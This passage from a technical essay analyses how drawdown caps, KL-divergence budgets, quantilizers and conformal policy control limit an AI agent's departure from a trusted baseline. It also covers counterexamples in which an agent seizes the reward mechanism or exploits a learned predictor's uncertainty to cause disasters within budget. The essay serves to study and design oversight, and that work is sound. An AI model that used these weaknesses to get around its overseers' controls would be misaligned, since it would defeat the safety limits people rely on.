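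If the operator can divide the work, the agent need not be locked out completely. With 3 of slack and a worst loss of 4, the agent could safely handle 75% of a website's visitors while the baseline handled the rest. If the agent always takes the largest share allowed, it handles 75% of step 4, 19% of step 5 and 23% of step 6, and its lead ends at 2, the lowest value the cap permits. If it takes half the allowed share instead, each step can use up at most half the remaining slack, so the slack never reaches zero. This assumes that losses are proportional to the share of the work. Dividing the work is not an option for a vehicle, which only one controller can steer at a time.

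### How soon noise uses up the cap

An agent as good as the baseline will still have runs of bad luck, and these count toward the drawdown just as a real decline does. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until the first fall of size D. Brownian motion is the continuous version of a running total of many small, independent random steps, so it serves here as an approximation to the lead. If the agent gains μ per step on average and the noise in each step has standard deviation σ, the average time to a breach is

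(σ²e^(2μD/σ²) − σ² − 2μD) / (2μ²).

Landriault and colleagues credit the result behind this formula to H. M. Taylor. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) dates Taylor's work to 1975 and also credits later papers by Williams and Lehoczky.

When μ is zero, the formula reduces to D²/σ². *Drawdowns of diffusions* (2024) gives an exponential distribution with mean D, and therefore variance D², for the running peak at the breach. The lead at the breach is the peak minus D, so its mean is zero and its expected square is D². When σ is 1, that expected square equals the expected number of steps up to the breach. The average time to a breach is therefore D² steps, which matches the formula.

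The table applies the formula to noise of size 1 and shows the average number of steps before a breach.

| Average gain per step | Cap of 10 | Cap of 50 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 74 | 801 | 1,800 |
| 0 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| +0.05 | 144 | 28,483 | about 4.4 million |

An agent exactly as good as the baseline breaches a cap of 50 after approximately 2,500 steps on average. If the agent gains or loses exactly 1 at each step, the exact average is 2,550. An agent that gains an average of 0.05 per step takes more than 11 times as long to breach the cap, and one that loses an average of 0.05 takes about a third as long.

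A small cap hardly distinguishes good agents from bad ones. At a cap of 10, noise causes most of the breaches, so the better agent lasts only about twice as long as the worse one. At a cap of 100, it lasts more than 2,000 times as long. Doubling the cap from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the worse agent's running time but multiplies the better agent's by about 155. However, a larger cap also allows a larger loss.

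Landriault and colleagues show that, as long as there is some noise, an agent will eventually breach the cap with probability 1, however large its average gain. By their formulas, an agent that gains an average of 0.05 per step is certain to fall 50 below its peak at some point, although its lead averages about 1,424 by then. The same agent has only a 0.7% chance of ever falling to a fixed floor at −50.

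These figures assume independent noise of constant size. If an agent's errors cluster, perhaps because one misunderstanding affects many decisions, long losing runs are more common and breaches can come much sooner. An operator could estimate the noise by running the agent and the baseline on similar tasks, then choose a cap large enough for the intended length of deployment.

### What a restart costs

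Every noisy agent eventually reaches the cap, so an operator will want a way to let a good one resume. Hsieh's 2023 paper adds a restart to the portfolio rule. When the drawdown nears its limit, the rule resets the recorded drawdown to zero, treating the present value as a new peak. It also makes later trades smaller, by more if the restart comes late in the run.

Hsieh tested this on a world stock fund from January 2020 to September 2022, with a 10% limit. The account lost 8.4% without restarts and gained 21.0% with them, while holding the fund gained 10.6%. A second test used Bitcoin over the same period, with trading costs of 0.1%. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was −0.04 without restarts and 1.52 with them. The stock test included the crash of early 2020 and the recovery after it, which favours a rule that resumes investing after a fall. In a market that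 kept falling, each restart would have led to another loss.

The lemma covers each stretch between restarts but not the account as a whole. Hsieh reports a maximum drawdown of 10.00% in the stock test both with and without restarts, but no theorem guarantees this for the restarted account. Three stretches that each lose 10% would bring an account 27% below its original peak.

A cap on the fall in an agent's lead has the same weakness. With a cap of D and n restarts, the lead can fall (n + 1)D below its highest point. Unlimited restarts leave the total fall uncapped. Landriault and colleagues study this case, in which the running peak drops to the present value after each breach. The average time between breaches then equals the average time to the first breach. An agent that loses 0.05 per step would breach a cap of 50 about 125 times in 100,000 steps and end with an average lead of −5,000.

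Limiting the number of restarts restores a cap on the total, but it locks out good agents much sooner. Suppose the operator wants the lead never to fall more than 50 below its highest point and splits that allowance into five stretches capped at 10 each. By the figures in the table, an agent that gains 0.05 per step would then last 718 steps on average, compared with 28,483 under a single cap of 50. An agent that loses 0.05 per step would last 368 steps, compared with 801. The five small caps give the same worst-case protection, but under them the good agent lasts only about twice as long as the bad one.

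A safer restart would keep the baseline running while the agent makes proposals that are scored but not carried out. The agent would regain control once its hypothetical lead returned to the old peak. This requires an operator who can score proposals without carrying them out, as in some forecasting tasks. The formulas of Landriault and colleagues suggest that the test would be strict. After a fall of 50, an agent that loses 0.05 per step has a 0.7% chance of ever recovering, while one that gains 0.05 per step recovers after 1,000 steps on average. An agent exactly as good as the baseline also recovers eventually, but its average wait is infinite. This proposal again relies on an argument that results from another setting apply here, and it fails if the scores for untested actions are wrong.

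### Losses that cancel out

Resetting the slack at each new peak limits an agent's credit but doesn't remove it. Suppose the cap is 50 and an agent starts with no lead, then repeatedly gains 40 and loses 40. After 1,000 cycles it has caused losses of 40,000 and its lead is back at zero, but it has never breached the cap because its drawdown never exceeds 40.

Whether this matters depends on who bears the losses. An investor who gains 40 and then loses 40 is back where they started. But if an agent's gains go to a company and its losses fall on customers, the gains don't compensate the people harmed. A budget like Chen's toll, which gives no credit for safe or profitable actions, would count all of the customers' losses if each action's toll reflected the loss it caused. An operator who cares both about losses that gains can offset and about losses they can't would need two totals.

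Low regret does not rule out a single large excursion either. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, studied a controller that must hold a quantity near zero. Each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed but unknown number between −Δ and Δ. The controller then adds a correction, and an adversary adds a disturbance of up to 1. The problem has no baseline policy, and "peak" here means the farthest the quantity gets from zero.

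Ho proves that the smallest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The adversary first pushes the quantity from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing about the unknown multiplier. The multiplier can then take the quantity to Δ or −Δ, and a second push can move it 1 further from zero. The best controller tracks which multipliers fit the data so far and acts as though the middle one were correct. A peak of 1 + Δ reveals the multiplier exactly, so the controller can hold the quantity within 1 of zero from then on.

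Ho then constructs a different controller with low regret but an unlimited peak. It injects larger and larger test signals at steps whose numbers double each time, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16. Regret here is the number of steps on which the quantity is too far from zero, minus the same count for a controller that knows the multiplier. Each test adds at most three such steps, so regret grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. But the tests have no maximum size, so the quantity can get arbitrarily far from zero.

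The controller with the best possible peak can have high regret. If the adversary gives the quantity one small push and the multiplier is 1, the quantity stays at 1/(Δ + 1) forever. The data then fit every multiplier in the range, so the controller never learns to correct the error. Its regret, measured by total distance from zero, grows by the same amount at every step, which is one sixth when Δ is 5. The conflict remains even when total distance is the measure in both cases. Ho describes a probing controller whose regret then grows only with the square root of the length of the run, but whose peak is still unlimited.

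A drawdown cap would catch both controllers if the baseline knew the multiplier. One controller's steady loss of one sixth per step would use up a cap of 50 after 300 steps, and the other could breach it in a single step with a large enough test signal. Preventing the single-step breach would require limiting the size of the test signal, which is the bound b again. Operators rarely have a baseline this well informed, but the comparison shows why a proof of low regret cannot replace a limit on drawdown.

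### A certified drawdown for a code agent

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, apply drawdown directly to an AI agent that fixes software bugs. The weights of its language model never change, but the agent writes notes on what it has learned, stores them in a memory bank and consults them in later tasks. Even if each note looks sensible, the collection can grow until it misleads the agent. Drawdown here is how far the agent's success rate at the end of a run lies below the highest rate it reached.

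Their method, called VALVE, puts a gate between new notes and the memory bank:

1. The agent attempts a task three times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, it compares them and proposes up to six notes.
2. The system runs the agent on 50 separate test tasks, with and without the proposed notes.
3. It adds the notes only if the success rate on those tasks rises by at least 2 percentage points. Otherwise the old bank stays in use.

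The gate limits how often the memory can change. If each accepted proposal raises the score on the same 50 tasks by at least 2 points, the gate can accept at most 50 proposals before the score reaches 100%. This does not prove that the agent improves on other tasks, since the notes may suit those 50 by chance. Li and colleagues therefore measure the drawdown on 100 further tasks that the gate never uses, and add a margin for sampling error. With high probability, the true drawdown over all tasks of the same kind is no larger than this sum.

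The experiments covered three language models and four software projects, with about 1,000 tasks in each of the 12 runs. With the gate, the average success rate rose from 63.9% to 78.9%. Without it, the rate ended at 64.9%, and four runs finished below their starting point. The gate reduced the average drawdown from 6.1 points to 1.5. The benefit was largest for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Without the gate, it first improved by 5.6 points on average and then ended 6.5 points below its starting level. With the gate, it ended 19.6 points above that level.

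The gated runs took 122 hours on average, compared with 51 without the gate, because each proposal needs its own test. Fewer test tasks may be enough. In one project, the final success rate was 80.0% with no gate, 85.0% with 10 test tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. This comparison covers only one model and one project, so 30 may not be enough elsewhere.

The certificate is much weaker than the measured result. For a run with eight different versions of the memory bank, it adds a margin of 6.5 points to the measured drawdown, assuming a limit on how much results vary between tasks. A run with the average measured drawdown of 1.5 points therefore has a certified limit of 8.0 points, which is larger than the average drawdown measured without any gate. The experiments are good evidence that the gate helps, but the certificate alone would not show this.

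Li and colleagues also bound the harm from each accepted update, accounting for the gate's reuse of the same 50 tasks, but this bound is even looser. By their formula, with the same assumption about variation, 95% confidence and 100 proposals per run, the first update to pass with the minimum gain of 2 points could still lower the true success rate by about 12 points. A larger test set would tighten the bound, but checking each proposal would then require running more tasks.

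This guarantee also differs in kind from the portfolio theorems. It compares the highest success rate with the final one, so a deep fall in the middle of a run does not count if the agent recovers. It covers average success and does not limit the damage from any one task. It also assumes that future tasks resemble the test tasks, which may stop being true as a software project changes. When a proposal fails, the agent falls back on its previous notes and never returns control to a separate trusted baseline.

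## Proofs that cap the change in action probabilities

A cap on action probabilities uses only the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Unlike shortfall and drawdown caps, it doesn't need a score for what the agent does. The proofs show that limiting how far these probabilities can differ also limits how likely any outcome can become, including outcomes nobody thought of.

### Adding up divergence over a run

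Let h be everything the agent has seen and done before a step, π(a | h) the probability that it takes action a next, and π₀(a | h) the same probability for the baseline. The world responds to the same history and action in the same way under both policies, so its probabilities cancel when the agent's probability of a whole run is divided by the baseline's. The log of that ratio is therefore the sum of ln(π(a | h)/π₀(a | h)) over the steps of the run. The KL divergence for whole runs is the average of this sum over the runs the agent might produce, weighted by how likely the agent is to produce each one.

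The *chain rule* follows:

KL of the run = sum over steps of the expected KL at each step,

where the expectation is over the histories that the agent itself produces. Suppose the baseline tosses a coin between A and B at each of two steps. The agent picks A with probability 0.9 at the first step, which costs 0.368 nats. After A it copies the baseline, and after B it again picks A with probability 0.9. The second step therefore costs 0.368 nats in only 10% of runs, or 0.037 on average, and the total is 0.405.

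If each step departs from the baseline by at most 0.001 nats, a run of 1,000 steps departs by at most 1 nat in total. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this bound for language models, where each step adds one token (a word or part of a word).

An operator can also enforce a limit on the total directly, with a gate like the one Chen proposes for tolls. Before each step, the gate subtracts the KL divergence between the agent's and the baseline's action probabilities from a budget that, like Chen's, never refills. If too little remains, the baseline chooses the action instead. The recorded sum never exceeds the budget, so by the chain rule the KL divergence of the whole run doesn't either. The gate needs both policies' exact probabilities, which are much harder to recover afterward from logs.

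Limiting each probability ratio without tracking the total gives a much weaker bound. Training methods for language models often try to keep the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives a bound on the resulting KL divergence that grows in proportion to the text's length. With that range, the bound for 1,000 tokens is 223 nats, although it is tighter when the updates are small.

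A budget on actions also counts differences that don't affect the result. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) studies policies that build each action through a series of small random adjustments. The KL over the whole series equals the KL of the final action plus a term for how differently the two policies reach the same action. In 24 test settings, the final action accounted for at least about 40% of the total. Similarly, an agent uses up budget when it rewords an email without changing its meaning. The limit on harm still holds, but the agent has less room for useful changes.

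The chain rule also lets an operator divide one budget between different kinds of choice. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) splits the budget that limits an adversary that makes a simulated task harder. One part covers the adversary's choice among simulators, and the rest covers how much it changes events inside the chosen one. An operator could similarly reserve 0.2 nats for an agent's choice of plan and 0.8 for the steps that carry it out.

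### How likely a disaster can become

Suppose a disaster has probability q under the baseline and p under the agent. Recording only whether it happened discards information, and discarding information can never increase KL divergence, a fact called the data-processing inequality. A budget of K nats for the run therefore requires

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the limit on the agent's probability of causing the disaster. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to a desirable event, a language model solving a mathematics problem.

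A looser version shows how the limit behaves. The parts of the left side that contain only p lower it by at most ln 2, so

p ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

The bound depends on the baseline's probability of disaster, q, only through ln(1/q). Making the baseline a thousand times safer, from one disaster in a million runs to one in a billion, raises ln(1/q) only from 13.8 to 20.7. The table gives the exact limits for a cap of 1 nat, next to those for a density-ratio cap of e (about 2.72) over the whole run.

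| Probability under the baseline | Highest probability with 1 nat of KL | Highest probability with a density-ratio cap of e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 2.7 in a trillion |

Smaller budgets lower the limit, but possibly by less than safety requires. If a disaster has a baseline probability of one in a million, a budget of 0.1 nats limits its probability under the agent to 1.2%. A budget of 0.01 nats limits it to 0.16%, which is still about 1,600 times the baseline probability.

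An agent can actually reach the 9.5% level. Suppose it causes the disaster in 9.5% of runs and otherwise behaves exactly as the baseline does in runs without one. The log-ratio is about 11.5 in the disastrous runs and −0.1 in the rest, which averages 1. The average stays within the budget, but a minority of runs far exceed it, just as the average safety cost can be low even when a few runs are very bad. The gate described above does not prevent this if a single action can cause the disaster, because the gate subtracts the average divergence before the agent draws its action.

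Whether a limit on each step helps depends on how many steps give the agent a chance to cause a disaster. Suppose the limit is 0.001 nats per step. If the disaster is possible at only one step, where the baseline causes it with probability one in a million, the agent can raise that probability to at most 0.023%. If it is possible at each of 1,000 steps, with a baseline probability of one in a billion each time, the agent can raise the probability to about 0.0095% per step, or 9.1% over the whole run.

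Legitimate corrections can require more KL than this gamble. Park (2026) calculates in *Behavioural feasible set* how much KL it takes to bring a preference between two options down to even odds. The answer is 0.51 nats if the baseline picks one option with probability 0.90, 1.61 nats at 0.99 and 2.76 nats at 0.999. An agent capped at 1 nat therefore can't bring a mistaken 99% preference down to even odds, although the same cap would let it raise the probability of a disaster in a run from one in a million to 9.5%.

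Pinsker's inequality is more useful for common events and average rewards. It limits the change in any event's probability to √(K/2). If the total reward of a run always lies between 0 and 100, the agent's expected total can be at most 100√(K/2) below the baseline's. A KL budget of 0.02 nats therefore limits the expected shortfall to 10, while 1 nat limits it only to 71. The bound applies only to the average shortfall, and a long run needs a very small budget per step for it to be useful.

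### Density-ratio caps and quantilizers

If a density-ratio cap of C applies to every possible run, any disaster is at most C times as likely as it is under the baseline. The disaster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the runs that contain it, and each of these is at most C times its baseline value. So the last column of the table keeps falling as the baseline's own risk falls.

The standard proposal of this kind is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the motivating example of an agent that is told to win as much money as possible on the stock market and has no reason to care whether it causes a crash.

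A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by a utility function, which scores how desirable each seems. It then draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities the baseline gave them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the baseline. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-ranked action the baseline could ever take.

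For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. If human traders cause hidden harm worth $10 per day on average, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of their plans (q = 0.01) causes at most $1,000 per day on average. The bound holds even if the utility function ranks the most harmful plans highest.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* treats Taylor's optimality theorem as more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem assumes that the operator has a safe baseline policy and knows only that the cost function is never negative. Suppose the operator requires that, for every such function, the agent's expected cost be at most 1/q times the baseline's. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action and 0 to all others, so the agent can take each action with at most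 1/q times its baseline probability. The best policy under these limits is a quantilizer, which gives actions their maximum probability in order, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1.

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the baseline's actions has a KL divergence from the baseline of at most ln(1/q) nats. Sampling from the top 37% gives about 1 nat, the same as the agent that causes a disaster in 9.5% of runs. The quantilizer is far safer against rare disasters because it spreads its departure over many outcomes and raises the probability of any one of them by at most a factor of e.

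A ratio cap limits rare successes as much as rare disasters. If the baseline would find an excellent plan only once in a million attempts, an agent capped at a factor of 100 finds it at most once in 10,000. The limit on harm is also a multiple of the harm the baseline already does, which is hard to know for very rare events when the baseline is itself a learned model.

Probability ratios multiply across decisions, so a cap on each decision can allow a much larger ratio over the whole run. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual choices in a row, each with probability 10% under the baseline. The baseline causes the disaster once in ten billion runs on average. An agent that is allowed to make each choice ten times as likely can cause it in every run.

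To keep the whole run within a factor of e over 1,000 equal steps, each step's factor can be at most about 1.001. That lets the probability of a 50% choice rise only to 50.05%, while a per-step KL limit of 0.001 nats lets it rise to 52.2%. An operator can avoid dividing the allowance equally by tracking the ratio of the agent's probability to the baseline's for each action taken and multiplying these ratios together. If the product so far is 2 and the cap is 10, the agent may make no next action more than five times as likely as the baseline would. Once the product reaches 10, the agent must copy the baseline for the rest of the run. This keeps the ratio within the cap on every possible run, though the disaster can still happen.

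If an agent can plan completely before acting, a simple alternative is to sample N plans from the baseline and carry out the best one. This makes no plan more than N times as likely as it was under the baseline, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the N samples. With 16 samples, a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline has at most a 16-in-a-million chance.

### A KL budget for a model of unknown safety

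Another LessWrong post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, applies a KL budget to a powerful language model that is not known to be safe. For the baseline, the post suggests a weaker model like GPT-4, which is capable but very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. At each step, the system mixes the two models' probabilities, giving the stronger model as much weight as the KL budget allows.

The proof assumes that the AI affects the future only through its output. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the futures that follow from the AI's output and the baseline's can't exceed the KL divergence between the two output distributions. The limit therefore covers even consequences that nobody measures.

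The post compares this with restricting how many bits an AI may send. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to give, and the weaker model would choose either with equal probability. The stronger model needs only one bit to choose, but an ordinary sentence takes a dozen or so tokens. If the rest of the sentence follows the weaker model, only the choice counts against the KL budget, and it uses ln 2 nats, or about 0.69, whereas a limit on message length would have to allow for every token.

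For a system that acts over many rounds, the post recommends dividing one KL budget among them. KL behaves like a squared distance, so small changes use little of the budget. With 0.01 nats for each of 100 even choices between a good and a bad option, the agent can pick the good one about 57% of the time, which adds about seven good choices on average for a total of 1 nat. Making a single choice certain would use most of that nat and add only half a good choice on average. Spread over 10,000 choices, the same nat adds about 71 good ones, and the limit on the probability of any disaster does not change. But if each of 100 rounds had its own budget of 1 nat, the total would be 100 nats, far more than the 13.8 needed to make a one-in-a-million disaster certain.

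The post acknowledges that the protection is weak. Its bound on the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to the allowed KL, while the reward may rise more slowly. The bound also depends so weakly on the safety of the baseline that security measures adequate for the weaker model may fail against the stronger one. A reader adds that making an action certain requires only 27.6 nats, the natural logarithm of a trillion, even if its baseline probability is one in a trillion.

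The same reader suggests letting the stronger model choose only among the weaker model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%, and argues that this would exclude any deadly action with a baseline probability of at most 1%. That works if more likely safe actions fill the 98%, but it can fail if the baseline spreads its probability over many actions. For example, if the baseline has 199 harmless actions at about 0.5% each and one deadly action at 1%, the deadly action is the most likely and stays available.

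The post's experiment is small and uses artificial sequences with a reward between 0 and 5. A baseline trained to predict the sequences was confident about answers that earned little reward, and the best reward achievable within the budgets tested stayed well below the maximum. With an untrained baseline, the reward approached the maximum, although the trained baseline did better at small budgets. This fits Park's calculation that overturning a confident preference takes a large departure from the baseline. The author had not yet tried the method on real language models.

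The post also considers letting the system depart from the baseline by different amounts at different tokens. Evidence from training supports this. *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using problems from a mathematics competition as the test. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no change in probabilities with a training method called DAPO, and more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method.

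The team then swapped tokens between the two models' answers. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the original model's answers gradually recovered the performance gain, and inserting a similar number of the original model's choices into the trained model's answers erased it. An equal allowance for every token would therefore have left most of the budget unused while blocking the changes that produced the gain. The team measured a divergence other than KL, so its results do not show how many nats those changes would need.

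According to the post, the system should "fail gracefully" when the budget runs out by continuing as the weaker model would. This fallback works only if the weaker model can take over a task that the stronger one has begun. The post leaves open what would happen to the total if the stronger model noticed that it had taken an unlikely action and planned around it.

### Using data from the safe policy to set the cap

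All these methods need somebody to choose the size of the cap, and few operators know what 1 nat or a factor of 10 means for their own task. In *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator instead states a tolerated rate of harm, and data from the safe policy determine the cap. The operator needs a record of the safe policy's actions and whether each one broke a constraint, along with the probabilities that the safe and new policies give to any action.

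The example in the table has three actions, of which only C breaks the constraint. The operator will tolerate violations in 20% of actions.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | New policy with the cap at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 20% |

The method works as follows:

1. Choose a trial value of the cap, β, starting with a very small one. Limit each of the new policy's probabilities to β times the safe policy's, then rescale them to add up to 100%. At β = 2.5, the limit for C is 12.5%. The three probabilities are then 10%, 40% and 12.5%, and rescaling gives the last column.
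2. Estimate how often this capped policy would break the constraint. Each recorded action counts more if the capped policy takes it more often than the policy that produced the data. Here each recorded C counts four times, because its probability has risen from 5% to 20%.
3. Add an imaginary action with the worst possible loss and the largest weight any action could have. This allows for the next action, whose result nobody knows yet.
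4. If the weighted average is within the tolerance, try a larger β. Stop at the first failure and keep the last value that passed.
5. Draw an action from the new policy and accept it with the probability needed to produce the capped policy. At β = 2.5, the system accepts every A and B but only a quarter of the Cs, and draws again after each rejection.

Suppose the record holds 100 actions in exactly the safe policy's proportions. At β = 2.5, the five recorded Cs and the imaginary action bring the estimate to 23%, so this cap fails. The largest cap that passes is about 2.1, which gives C a probability of 17%. With 1,000 recorded actions, the imaginary one matters less, and C's probability can reach 19.7%. Because of the rescaling, β does not directly cap the final density ratio. At β = 2.5, for example, C is four times as likely as under the safe policy.

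If an operator estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest one that looked safe, the choice would favor policies whose estimated risk happened to be too low. The upward search limits this bias by stopping at the first failure and using the imaginary bad action.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the action at a given time t by

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where α is the tolerated loss and B is the largest possible loss. The quantity ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, on average and in relative terms, if a different observation were left out of the data. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem doesn't require the operator to know how the new policy was trained or what makes an action harmful.

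This guarantee covers one decision at a time. It holds on average over the situations the agent might meet and the data the operator might have collected, so it does not ensure that a particular action is safe in a particular situation. The method can choose actions in batches, but the bound then applies to the average action, not the number of violations in any one batch.

The theorem also does not cap total violations over a deployment. At a tolerance of 20%, 50 decisions could produce ten violations on average, and 500 decisions could produce 100. To expect at most five violations in 1,000 decisions, an operator would need a tolerance of 0.5% per decision, with ε close to zero. The safe policy would also have to meet that standard. Even if all the weights were equal and the record contained no violations, the record would need at least 199 actions to offset the imaginary bad one.

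The theorem also assumes that losses have a known maximum, that every action one policy might take has some probability under the others, and that the situations the agent meets keep the same distribution. Prinster and colleagues say that operators may need to recalibrate if that distribution shifts. The theorem's weights take too much computation to calculate exactly, so the practical version treats all past policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The proof therefore does not strictly cover the practical version.

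In the experiments, the method kept violations near or below the stated tolerance. One test used three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. A learner chose which records to study next, and some choices violated an artificial constraint. The method held the violation rate at the 20% tolerance while prediction errors fell, in some cases further than they did without the cap.

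A second test used a small language model with 14 million parameters to improve artificial sequences that imitate protein design problems. Without the cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap limited that share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences. In a third test, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, an existing constrained method exceeded a 40% violation rate at all three settings tried. The capped version stayed well below 40% and achieved similar or better rewards.

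Prinster and colleagues show that a cap can sometimes improve performance as well as safety. Tolerances of 20% to more than 60% suit a laboratory search in which an invalid proposal wastes a trial. Results at those tolerances provide little evidence about deployments where one violation in 1,000 would be too many.

### How large a budget an imperfect reward can support

A larger departure from the baseline can cause disasters, and if the agent optimizes the wrong reward, the departure can also worsen the performance it was meant to improve. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, and this model is only a proxy for what people want.

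In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing such a proxy, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the agent moved away from its starting policy, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell even though the agent was still optimizing the proxy. They also varied the amount of comparison data but found no clear rule for how it changed the result.

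Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive such a rule from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the possible answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers. With a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain over the baseline is at most

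σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits. The baseline chooses without information about the rewards, so its average gain is zero, and a departure of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The second limit applies however large the budget is, because the agent has no information about answers that appear in no comparison. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a prompt, and the best of these exceeds the average by only a limited amount. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit.

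The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If 1% of answers are relevant, the second limit corresponds to a budget of 3.0 nats for 1,000 comparisons, 7.6 for 100,000 and 12.2 for 10 million. So 10,000 times as much data supports only about four times the budget and, by the formula, about twice the gain. A smaller budget misses some of the possible improvement, while a larger one risks the decline that Gao and colleagues found. These figures are only a guide, because p is an idealised quantity that developers can't measure directly from their data.

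The experiments support the dependence on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. Their rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward and fitted much better than linear or square-root growth in the amount of data. It also held when they added noise to the comparisons. The judge was a model, so the results do not show how well the rule would predict human satisfaction.

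A budget chosen to get the most from a reward model can be far too large to prevent disasters. With 7.6 nats, the bad-event bound allows a one-in-a-million disaster to reach a probability of 60%. Keeping that probability below 1% through KL alone would require a budget of about 0.08 nats, which by the formula would reduce the maximum expected gain from 3.9σ to 0.4σ. A density-ratio cap of 2,000 also keeps the KL within 7.6 nats, but it limits the disaster's probability to 0.2%.

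## Counterexamples: when the trusted baseline is itself a learned model

The proofs about action probabilities assume that the baseline is the policy people trust, but it is often only a model of that policy. Nobody can write down how likely a careful human operator is to take each possible action, so developers train a model to predict operators' actions and compare the agent with that model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL cap can then fail, even if the operators never misbehave and the model makes the best use of its data.

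In this setting, people follow the trusted policy, and a predictor trained on a record of their actions serves as the baseline. The agent maximises a reward while keeping its total KL divergence from the predictor within a budget for the whole run. The reward is imperfect, and the paper considers the case where the agent can get near-maximal reward only through harmful strategies, such as seizing control of the mechanism that assigns reward. A useful cap would at least prevent the agent from getting near-maximal reward.

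### What training a predictor leaves open

KL divergence depends on whose actions it averages over. A cap on the agent limits the divergence averaged over the agent's actions, but training a predictor reduces the divergence averaged over people's actions. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) also averages over people's actions when it defines imitation error. Measured this way, the divergence rises sharply if the predictor rules out something people do, but barely rises if it gives a little probability to something they never do.

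Suppose the operators never delete a backup, but the predictor gives deletion a probability of 0.1% at each step. This error adds only 0.001 nats per step to the training loss. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero KL divergence from it, yet has a 63% chance of deleting a backup within 1,000 steps. The agent's KL divergence from the operators is infinite because they never delete backups. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent's divergence from the trusted policy can be infinite no matter how close both are to the predictor.

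Developers can't tell from the training loss how far a learned predictor is from the expert. As *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* explains, the loss also includes the unpredictability of the expert's own behaviour. Developers can still use the loss to rank two predictors on the same data.

Errors can also build up once a predictor acts for itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp puts it in a situation its training data never covered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell for tasks of T steps. If an imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations its demonstrator meets, the bound on its errors when it acts alone is T²ε. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 100 steps, that bound is 1. A better training method lowers it to roughly Tε, or 0.01, but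 only in environments where the imitator can recover from mistakes.

Sometimes no learner can avoid the problem. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs two physical systems that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner could keep either system stable by doing nothing, but then it would imitate the expert badly. The result depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to its actions.

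### How an agent can use the predictor's doubt

An imperfect imitator isn't necessarily dangerous when it acts alone. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction and explain why they think each fails. The counterexample also needs an optimiser that searches for unlikely actions the imitator has not ruled out.

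The predictor in the theorem is Bayesian. It starts with many hypotheses about how people behave, gives each a weight, and raises the weights of those that fit the record. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. The hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate behaviour, and each additional bit of program length halves the starting weight. This ideal form of prediction, called Solomonoff induction, favours simple explanations but never rules out a complicated one that fits the data.

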